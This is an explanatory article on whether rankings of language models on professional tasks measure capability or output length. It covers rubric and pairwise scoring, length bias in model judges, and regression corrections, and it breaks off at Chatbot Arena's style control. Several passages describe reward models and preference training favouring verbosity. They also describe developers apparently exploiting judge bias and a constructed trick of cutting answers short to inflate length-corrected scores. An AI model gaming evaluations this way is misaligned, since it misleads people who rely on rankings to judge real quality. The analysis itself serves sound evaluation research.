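# Do rankings of language models on professional tasks measure capability or output length?

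## How are language models ranked on professional writing tasks, and where does length come in?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request. Laboratories, testing firms and buyers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, and publish the results as ranked tables, or leaderboards. Many benchmarks consist of questions with one right answer, while others consist of professional tasks, such as summarising a lawsuit, answering a doctor's question or writing the brief from which a military staff will plan. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI, draws its tasks from 44 occupations. It reports how often graders preferred a model's work to a professional's, by sector, occupation and file type.

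Longer answers often score higher on professional writing tasks. Graders may favour length itself, or longer answers may contain more of what graders are looking for. The difference matters to anyone using these rankings to choose a model, because a high score could reflect verbosity rather than knowledge.

### Why there is no answer key

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary, an opinion or a plan, have many acceptable answers. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, uses the law exam as its main example. German students write an opinion on a set of facts, more than one solution is defensible, and no answer key can list every text that deserves a pass. Experts also disagree on the marks. In one study that Nagl cites, 15 or 16 markers graded each script from a practice exam with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for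 the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Planning tasks are also hard to grade against a single reference answer. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave models packets of ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and asked for the brief with which a military staff begins its planning. Two sound briefs can differ in wording, order and emphasis, so comparing either with a reference brief would mostly measure resemblance.

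### Four ways to score an answer

The oldest automatic scoring method counts the words or word sequences that a model's answer shares with a text written by an expert. ROUGE, a measure from 2004, is the usual choice for summaries. If the expert wrote "the court dismissed the claim in March", a model that writes "in March the judge threw out the suit" matches four of the seven words, while one that writes "the court dismissed the appeal in March" matches six despite getting the facts wrong. Extra words can't lower the count unless the formula penalizes them. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) lists length bias among the weaknesses of overlap measures. Nagl reports correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 between ROUGE and experts' scores on legal summaries.

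Expert rubrics replace the reference answer with a list of separate requirements, each of which the grader marks as met or not met. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark in finance and law, requires every criterion to test only one thing and to have a yes-or-no answer on which most readers would agree. In *ProfBench* (2025), which covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, 62.9% of the criteria concern reasoning and 34.1% concern finding the right information. The remaining 3.0% concern style, the category that could reward brevity, and most of those are about formatting. When the requirements are facts to report, the rubric is a checklist. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses a 26-item checklist for summaries of civil rights lawsuits, with entries such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought.

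The scoring rule in MA-Bench shows how extra text can affect a rubric score. Each requirement is worth 9, 5 or 2 points, depending on its importance, and each listed mistake deducts 5 or 9. The net points are then divided by the most a brief could earn. For example, a rubric might have three requirements worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one mistake worth −5. A brief that meets the requirements worth 9 and 2 but makes the mistake scores (9 + 2 − 5) / 16 = 0.375. Adding a paragraph raises that score if it meets the missing requirement. An irrelevant paragraph leaves the score unchanged, and a paragraph lowers it only if it contains a mistake listed in the rubric.

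A grader can also read the whole answer and give it a single mark. Experts are slow and expensive, so benchmark builders often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Its marks depend heavily on the material it is given. In the German studies collected by Nagl, models that graded criminal-law solutions without a sample solution or a rubric gave marks almost unrelated to the human ones. On a different set of cases, the marks of a judge with a reference solution and ten general criteria had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of three human graders. Model judges also check answers against rubric items, so the methods overlap in practice. But an overall mark leaves the most room for the grader's impressions, and an answer's length is one of the easiest things to form an impression of.

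In the remaining method, a judge only picks the better of two answers. People seem to find this easier. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising attorneys graded answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. In the simplest version of the method, every model is compared with the same opponent, and its win rate is the percentage of comparisons it wins. The AlpacaEval leaderboard works this way, with 805 instructions and one baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) set out to repair it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*.

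The Bradley-Terry statistical model estimates the strength of each of many language models from their wins and losses in pairwise comparisons. The Elo scale, also used in chess, expresses these strengths as points, so that the chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

- If A stands at 1,200 and B at 1,000, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)) = 76% of comparisons.
- If A wins 75 comparisons out of 100, the gap that fits is 400 × log₁₀(75/25), or about 191 points.

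The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, applies a refinement of this method to the GDPval tasks. A judge drawn from a panel of three models ranks two submissions for the same task without knowing which models wrote them. The firm then fits ratings to all the verdicts. The ratings reflect which submissions won but not why, so a win due to length counts as much as a win due to quality.

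### The statistics that appear beside the scores

Recall is the share of the wanted facts that an answer contains, and precision is the share of the answer's facts that are wanted or correct. If an expert wants ten facts and a summary reports eight, six of which are on the expert's list, recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 6/8, or 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%. If the model writes twice as much and reports sixteen facts, eight of them wanted, recall rises to 80%, precision falls to 50%, and F1 falls to about 62%. The longer summary would therefore score higher than the shorter one on a benchmark that uses recall, but lower on one that uses F1. In practice, recall is often the lower of the two measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Dou and colleagues tested, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3.

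Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. If four models write 500, 700, 900 and 1,200 words on average and score 40, 55, 50 and 60, the rankings by length and score differ only in the order of the middle two models, and the correlation is 0.8. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues let twenty models write as much as they liked, the correlation between length and score was 0.70.

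That figure is a system-level correlation, with one point per model, computed from averages. An instance-level correlation uses single answers, and it can come out quite differently. Here are three invented models on two questions:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 words, score 80 | 1,400 words, score 30 | 850 words, score 55 |
| Model B | 350 words, score 84 | 1,500 words, score 34 | 925 words, score 59 |
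| Model C | 400 words, score 88 | 1,600 words, score 38 | 1,000 words, score 63 |

The Spearman correlation between length and score is 1 over the averages but −0.54 over the six single answers, because every model writes long answers to the hard question and gets low marks on it. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) also defines a variant that computes the correlation within each source text and then averages the results, which would give 1 again here. Real data show a smaller gap. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that BLEU, an overlap measure for translation, had a correlation with human judgments above 0.9 across translation systems but below 0.5 across sentences. A reported correlation between length and score therefore means little unless the reader knows whether each data point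 is an average or a single answer.

### The answer and the hidden reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply. From here on, output length means the length of only the answer the user sees, measured in words, characters or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Reasoning tokens and answer tokens are easy to mix up because providers count them together. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that the company bills reasoning tokens as output even though users can't see them. In its sample record, a reply uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. That leaves about 160 for the answer, so using the total as the length of the answer would overstate it by a factor of about seven.

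A grader who sees only the final answer cannot reward the length of the reasoning behind it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, showed its judge only the visible answer. Hidden reasoning could still improve the answer, but it did not do so reliably in the planning test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of five models from low to high, which multiplied their reasoning tokens by ten to a hundred or so, but scores moved by at most 0.08, sometimes up and sometimes down. A chart of score against total output tokens, which include reasoning, is therefore poor evidence about length bias in either direction.

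### Three routes from length to score

Length bias is a grader's tendency to score a longer answer higher than its content warrants. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found this bias in some model judges and not in others. When graders have it, a model can rise in a ranking without any gain in knowledge by padding its answers with words that add no new relevant content. Its rank would drop if the padding were removed and the content kept.

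A longer answer has room for more of the items on a rubric, so even a neutral grader will tick more of them. The higher score reflects content the reader receives, but it also reflects how much the model wrote, which a user can often change with one line of instruction. Two models with the same knowledge but different default lengths would rank differently, and the terse one might catch up if asked for more detail.

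A model's ability can also affect both its score and the length of its answers. Stronger models may know more and, separately, write more. Length would then predict the score without contributing to it. Holding every model to the same length would leave the ranking roughly unchanged, while a flat deduction for long answers would unfairly push the best models down.

All of these produce the same upward slope on a chart, and even careful data may rule out only some of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better and a higher rubric score, after adjustment for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. Adjusting for the model removes stable differences in ability between models, but it does not separate a judge's preference for length from the effect of fuller content.

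One way to separate capability from length is to check whether a model judge rewards length more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this method on simulated ratings of short written requests, where the supporting phrases that make a request more appropriate also make it longer. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and at 0.56 with the model's, which suggests that the model may be rewarding length itself. The method assumes that human graders don't overvalue length, but they may. Nagl cites evidence that people's grades for written answers also rise with length.

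### Confounder or mediator

Statisticians distinguish confounders from mediators. A confounder distorts a comparison from outside. For example, a tester might tell only one model to answer in as much detail as possible. The instruction lengthens that model's answers and may raise its score, but it reflects the tester's choice rather than the model's ability. A mediator is something through which real quality affects the score. A lawyer who finds five problems in a contract needs more sentences than one who finds two, and the extra sentences earn marks because they describe the extra problems.

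Removing the effect of a confounder makes the comparison fairer, whereas removing the effect of a mediator discards some of the quality that the test was meant to measure. Dubois and colleagues call a preference for longer outputs a confounder, but later describe length as an "undesirable" mediator between the model and the judge's verdict. A model's output length does affect its score, but people dispute how much of that effect is due to content.

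### The two claims

Sceptics say the table ranks talkativeness. The serious version of this claim is that models do differ in knowledge, but differences in length move them up and down enough to make the order untrustworthy. If so, padding should raise scores, and the order should change once every model writes to the same length. The complaint rests on Nagl's standard that a valid grade should not reflect length and that nobody should be able to raise it by padding. Some benchmark builders already act on this concern. Artificial Analysis, for example, publishes length-adjusted scores for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

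The reply is that longer answers score higher because they contain more. The planning briefs give this some initial support, since Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues classed 60% of the missed requirements as outright omissions and under 2% as wrong or unsupported statements. When answers fail mostly by leaving things out, adding sentences can supply what is missing. If this explanation is right, padding should not raise scores, the additional words should contain facts the task calls for, and the models that lead without a length limit should still lead with one.

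The same ranking can partly reflect both capability and output length. Even if longer answers scored higher only because they covered more of the required material, the ranking would still miss part of capability, because professionals are also paid to select what matters. A commander who wants a brief in ten pages is testing whether the staff can do this, and a score that counts covered items at any length does not test it.

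## Do judges prefer longer answers for their length alone?

Padding can raise a model's rank only if judges reward words that add nothing. Some researchers test this by lengthening an answer without adding content and checking whether the judge prefers it. Others take ordinary answers from different models and look for a link between length and verdict. Their results range from a strong preference for longer answers to almost none, and differences in what the extra words contained explain much of the disagreement.

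### The early findings, 2023–24

Around 2023, researchers began using OpenAI's GPT-4 as a cheap substitute for human raters. They soon found that it tended to pick the longer of two answers of comparable quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) attributes this finding to papers from 2023 and 2024. Human raters also tended to prefer longer answers, and models acquired this preference through training.

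Developers commonly collect pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked the better one. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model learns to write more.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, looked for this habit at each stage. In 14 widely used collections, the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. The researchers then gave ten reward models three versions of GPT-4's answers. The average reward was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones, and all ten models rated the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. This doesn't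 prove a bias, since a detailed answer may deserve the higher reward. Finally, they compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on the marked pairs without a separate reward model. The training lengthened the average answer by 39 to 45%. In the largest version, the average rose from 184 words to 267.

Some newer reward models tend to favor concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to school mathematics problems. DeBERTa, an older model, chose correctly 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was the wordy one, but only 49.5% of the time when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. Of those four, AllenAI-Llama-8B had the widest gap, choosing correctly 81.2% of the time when the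 correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was wordy.

### Length or information?

Hu and colleagues argue that judges reward information, and that length matters because longer answers usually carry more of it. They split the quality Q that a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x into two parts:

Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D, or desirability, is the probability that the judge would accept the answer. It depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. H, or information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer a reader could not have predicted from the instruction and the preceding text. A sentence that repeats an earlier one therefore adds almost no information mass, however long it is. An answer wins a comparison when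 its Q is higher than the other answer's.

To test the first part, the researchers kept information mass roughly constant and changed desirability. They prompted GPT-4 to answer the AlpacaEval instructions with biased, contradictory, illogical or offensive text, or with long text full of broad, unrelated details. They also made a version by pasting its ordinary answer three times in a row. GPT-4 then judged each version against its ordinary answers, so a version of equal quality would win 50% of comparisons. The tripled answers won less than half and the answers with unrelated details won far less than half, whereas a judge that preferred length alone would have chosen both.

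To test the second part, they varied the amount of information by asking GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers. They also wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. This prompt alone raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16%, and the weaker GPT-3.5's win rate from 15.47% to 29.89%.

Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, a variant of AlpacaEval that replaces the fixed baseline answer with one about as long as the model's own. For each instruction, GPT-4 writes five baseline answers, of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The benchmark compares a model's answer with the baseline in the same range. To check the judge, 25 researchers and professionals from the technology industry made the same comparisons. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each kind of GPT-4 answer won.

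| Kind of answer | Fixed baseline, GPT-4 judging | Fixed baseline, people judging | Matched length, GPT-4 judging | Matched length, people judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 15.96 | 10.81 | 28.44 | 29.56 |
| Detailed | 65.83 | 61.61 | 55.36 | 56.02 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.16 | 66.70 | 57.81 | 58.88 |

Matching answers by length removed about two thirds of the amount by which the detailed answers' win rate exceeded 50%. The concise answers still lost heavily, perhaps because a 200-word range is too wide for matching short answers, since a 50-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one. People also penalized brevity more than GPT-4 did when the baseline was fixed, so GPT-4's preference for detail on everyday requests was close to the human one. Corrections that remove the whole effect of length can therefore move scores away from human judgments. The length-controlled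 win rate of Dubois and colleagues put the concise answers at 35.16%, much further from the human figure than the uncorrected score.

AdapAlpaca also shows how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. The training raised the largest TÜLU 2 model's win rate by 8.33 points against the fixed baseline and by 6.96 points at matched length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.73 and 3.20 points. Length therefore accounted for about a sixth of the largest model's apparent improvement and about a third of the smallest model's.

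However, the theory's two parts are flexible enough to accommodate almost any result. Entropy counts any unpredictable text, relevant or not, so a paragraph on the wrong subject has plenty of information mass. When such a paragraph loses, Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to low desirability. The same GPT-4 version from late 2023 also served as the judge and the baseline, and wrote most of the answers tested. The experiments show that this judge rejected crude padding, but not how it would have judged fluent elaboration that stays on the subject and adds no facts.

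### Two measurements from 2026 that disagree

*Judging the Judges* tested this kind of elaboration. For each of 50 questions in mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and then an expanded version with more detail but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call a tie or lean towards the shorter version. The paper scores each judge by the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter, so a judge that chose the longer answer 72% of the time and the shorter one 28% would score +0.44.

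Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, which suggests a slight preference for brevity. With only 50 pairs, though, an indifferent judge that never called a tie could score anywhere between about −0.28 and +0.28 by chance. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly outside that range, but Claude's reflects a net difference of only six pairs. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expansion" was shorter than the original, so the paper scored all the verdicts by actual length.

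A judge might choose longer answers because it has learned that they are usually more complete. To check that the judges could recognise completeness, the paper added 25 pairs, each comparing a full text of about 485 words with the same text cut to about 182. All five judges preferred the full text in 88 to 100% of pairs. A judge that preferred length alone would do the same, so the result is only weak evidence that the Llama and Gemini judges recognise completeness. It is stronger evidence for GPT-4o and Claude, because they showed no clear preference for answers lengthened with filler.

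*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges from nine providers. It measured the correlation between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers, using 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions with human verdicts. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, and 17 judges were below 0.005.

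The two papers share five judges, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The third column below gives the results of *Judging the Judges* with a more detailed prompt, which asks judges for a step-by-step analysis and for scores on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, simple prompt | Preference for the longer answer, elaborate prompt | Correlation found by Norman and colleagues |
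|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

Whether a judge prefers longer answers depends on its prompt as well as the model. GPT-4o looked neutral with the simple prompt but leaned towards longer answers with the elaborate one, and Claude's length-bias score changed sign. The elaborate prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a benchmark builder who chooses the prompt that best matches human verdicts may also introduce some length preference.

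The bigger difference is in the pairs of answers. *Judging the Judges* held content roughly constant and nearly tripled the length. In MT-Bench, the answers come from different models and differ in correctness, style and length at once. If one answer is right and the other is wrong, a judge can choose without considering length. So if judges favor the longer answer only when two answers are otherwise close in quality, that preference will look weak in a set where most pairs aren't close.

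This dilution can't explain the whole gap. Suppose that one MT-Bench pair in five is close, that Llama's preference for the longer answer is 0.44 in those pairs, and that length has no effect in the rest. The overall preference would be 0.2 × 0.44, or about 0.09, which is roughly eighty times the correlation that Norman and colleagues report for Llama. Smaller differences in length would reduce it further, as would pairs in which the longer answer was worse. The prompts also differed. Even so, the reported values are surprisingly uniform. If the true correlation were zero, estimates from 2,391 pairs would vary by about 0.02 in either direction by chance alone, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The values would vary less if the judges mostly agreed with one another, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact figures until someone repeats the calculation.

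*Judging the Judges* gives good reason to think that a model could win more comparisons before a Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro judge by elaborating on what it has already said. It doesn't show how much this has changed existing rankings, and its runs date from April to June 2025. Norman and colleagues also tested newer models, in March and April 2026, and their result suggests that length explains very little of the verdicts on ordinary chat answers. They didn't pad any answers, so their result doesn't show that padding fails. They also suppressed the hidden reasoning of judges that have it, and they warn against generalising beyond their single prompt. They nevertheless recommend that people who validate judges give length bias less attention, which seems premature for professional writing.

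### Ordinary answers on narrower tasks

Length predicts verdicts much better in some other sets of ordinary answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges compare the summaries. When the judges picked a winner, they chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.25. Two of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, also appear in the study by Norman and colleagues, where their correlations were 0.0103 and 0.0024.

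Zarei and colleagues then had every summary written to a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for revision until it was close enough to the target. The longer summary won only 57% of the time, the correlation fell to about 0.16, and the average length difference between winner and loser shrank to about one word. One word is unlikely to sway a judge, so the remaining correlation probably reflects something that tends to accompany length, such as denser content.

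Most of the original advantage therefore depended on length, but the experiment doesn't separate a preference for padding from a preference for the facts that longer summaries can include. Thirteen words in a news summary can hold a name, a number and a result, and a shorter summary has to leave something out.

It also suggests why length matters more here than in MT-Bench. The four summarising models were all capable and their summaries nearly paraphrased one another, whereas MT-Bench includes answers of very unequal quality. With the lengths equalised, the judges often chose by the order of presentation. When Zarei and colleagues forced a choice and swapped the order of the two summaries, the judges reversed their preference in 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges may also use length as a tie-breaker. If so, length would distort rankings most among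 the top models on a leaderboard, whose answers are hardest to tell apart.

Medical comparisons show a similar link. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that length had a larger effect in conversations than in single answers. Doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.66 places better in two-turn conversations and 3.00 places better in six-turn ones. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared medically trained versions of several open models with the originals. The trained version of EuroLLM-22B won 59.0% of all comparisons but only 45.5% of those between answers of similar length, where the original did better. For OLMo-2-32B the win rate fell from 82.3% to 74.0%, and for Gemma-3-27B it hardly changed. The sets of similar-length answers were small, with only 6 to 50 questions for four of the models, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

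Comparing model judges' scores with human scores gives a cleaner estimate of any preference for length that the judges add. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which asks questions about computer code, subtracted the human score from the model judges' score for each answer and found that the difference had a correlation of 0.179 with answer length. The judges gave lower scores than people did at every length, so the correlation means only that this gap tended to narrow as answers grew longer. Length explained only about 3% of the variation in the difference.

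### Padding and elaboration that looks substantial

In the experiments above, judges treated different kinds of extra text differently. Answers padded with repeated text or unrelated details lost in the tests by Hu and colleagues. In *Judging the Judges*, three of the five judges preferred answers with on-topic elaboration that added no new facts. Extra text that looks informative but is wrong is a more serious problem.

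*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question is about the name of a park. One answer correctly explains that the picture doesn't show the name, while the other gives an invented name and claims that it appears on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the name was not visible.

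To measure this tendency, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the more informative answer in each pair without showing it the picture. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred the more or the less informative answer. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a gap of 59 points. Splitting the pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer gave a gap of only 32.9 points. When the two answers were nearly equal in length, the informativeness gap was 44.6 points. Across four judges and two benchmarks, the gap for such pairs ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points.

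Matching lengths, as AdapAlpaca does, would therefore leave much of this preference in place. The researchers had more success when they made the judge correct both answers against the picture before choosing between them. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%, but a gap of 44.8 points remained.

The study treats the human verdicts as correct and relies on GPT-4o to decide what counts as informative. Its judges also had particular difficulty with pictures, since removing the picture barely lowered their accuracy. But a judge that reads a legal or medical answer without the case file has a similar problem, because it can see that a claim is specific but can't check whether it is true. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports this kind of pattern in clinical answers. The winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, and models that won more comparisons tended to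 score worse on the criteria that matter for safety.

### Do human experts share the preference?

Ordinary users tend to choose longer answers. Researchers often measure this by adding a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model. A positive coefficient means that longer answers win more often than the language models' strengths would predict. In *Search Arena* (2025), where the public compares chatbots that can search the web, the coefficient was 0.334. It was only 0.156 for questions that ask for a fact, so users seem to want length mainly where there is more to explain.

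Researchers who voted on answers to scientific questions showed a weaker preference for longer answers. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 for them, compared with 0.25 for the general public in Chatbot Arena. Expertise may not be the only reason, since SciArena also puts all answers into a standard format before the vote, which removes some of the style differences that accompany length.

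*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, with votes from 102 researchers. Its statistical model controls for the number and variety of citations, and for an estimate of each answer's unique content, meaning content missing from the other answer. With these held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length lowered an answer's chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same increase in unique content raised it by 4.2 points. These controls suit the question of length alone because they set aside the credit a longer answer earns by covering more.

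Hou and colleagues also gave the same pairs to four model judges. Even after the adjustment, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B strongly preferred longer answers, a preference the experts didn't share. Skywork, which its developers trained specifically to judge, showed a negligible preference. Adding an instruction to the prompt to counter length bias left at least 97% of the verdicts unchanged.

Doctors' choices provide similar evidence. In *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians compare answers to their own medical questions, the median length was 4,386 characters for preferred answers and 3,804 for the others. When the statistical model also included headers, lists, bold text and citations, the coefficient for length was close to zero, but lists and bold text still mattered. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) likewise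 found that the effects of length, formatting and vocabulary overlap in the votes of ordinary French users.

Model judges may overvalue layout as well. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges preferred text with headings, bullet points and bold type to plain prose with the same content, by margins of 0.40 to 0.76. For these four, the preference for formatting was usually much larger than the preference for length, and at least roughly as large in every case. Two human annotators who saw 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

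Asking annotators to explain their votes might also reduce length bias, but the evidence is weak. *SocialArena* (2026) required a justification for every vote, and the longer answer won 51.05% of comparisons. However, the median difference between the two answers was three tokens, so the annotators had almost no difference in length to reward.

The evidence on experts is encouraging but indirect, because none of these studies gave experts a padded and an unpadded version of the same answer. The clinicians and researchers chose longer answers more often in the raw votes, and the preference disappeared only after statistical adjustment for content or layout.

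## Can the effect of length be removed from a leaderboard by regression?

The builder of a leaderboard based on pairwise comparisons knows which answer won each comparison and how long both answers were. Regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome, can use this record to estimate how much length contributes to winning. The builder then recalculates every score as if the two answers had been equally long. The verdicts determine the size of this adjustment, whereas someone has to choose the size of a fixed deduction per character. Unlike AdapAlpaca, regression also doesn't require anyone to write new baseline answers.

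### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on more than 120 models. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the formula is:

P(m wins) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(ΔL / σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. A total of zero gives 50%, and a positive total gives more. The total has three parts:

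- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- **Length:** ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further stretch of text counts for less. The coefficient φ_m is the strength of the link between length and the verdicts on this model.
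- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which may be better at coding than at other tasks, for example. The ψ terms allow this difficulty to affect each model differently.

To correct the score, the researchers set ΔL to zero. Since tanh(0) is zero, the length term disappears and the other two remain. They use those two terms to calculate the probability of a win for every instruction, and the average is the length-controlled win rate.

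Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline (θ_m − θ_b = −0.40) and an instruction suits it slightly, which adds 0.10. Its answer has 400 words, the baseline's has 250, and σ is 150 words, so tanh(ΔL / σ) = tanh(1) = 0.76. If φ_m is 0.90, length adds 0.90 × 0.76, about 0.69. The total is 0.39, so the model should win 60% of such comparisons. Without the length term, the total is −0.30 and the corrected chance is 43%. Another 150 words would have raised the uncorrected chance only to 64%, because tanh is already close to its limit.

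The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 43% into 57%. The researchers estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, using all the models, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily a user could change the scores. They told several models either to "answer with as much detail as possible" or to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. The table gives win rates in per cent.

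| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Changing one line of instruction moved GPT-4 Turbo's score across a range of 41 points before the correction and about 10 points after it. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral but less well for Claude 2.1. Even after the correction, asking Claude for detail raised its score by five points, enough to match the June 2023 GPT-4's ordinary answers. The method may not have failed here, because asking for detail can also improve an answer's content.

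The correction also changed the leaderboard's order. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A Snorkel model built on Mistral, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained on preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

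They then compared the leaderboard with Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence that this improvement is real is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters also tend to prefer longer answers, and its ranking at the time did not correct for length. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the GPT-4 judge gave length more weight than the voters did, but it doesn't establish that length deserves no weight.

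A correction can also create a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer cuts most of a model's answers to a few characters, keeping intact only those that beat baseline answers of about the same length. The regression will then estimate that the model wins whenever the lengths are equal, and attribute all its losses to short answers. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ_m, so that the regression would attribute poor performance to the model terms before the length term. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

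Simpler corrections performed nearly as well in some respects. Dividing the win rate by a function of the average length difference gave a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena and was harder to exploit by cutting answers short. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers gave a correlation of 0.95, but cutting answers short raised a model's score by 40.8 points.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

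In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes. Some users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which adds four features of style to the Bradley-Terry model:

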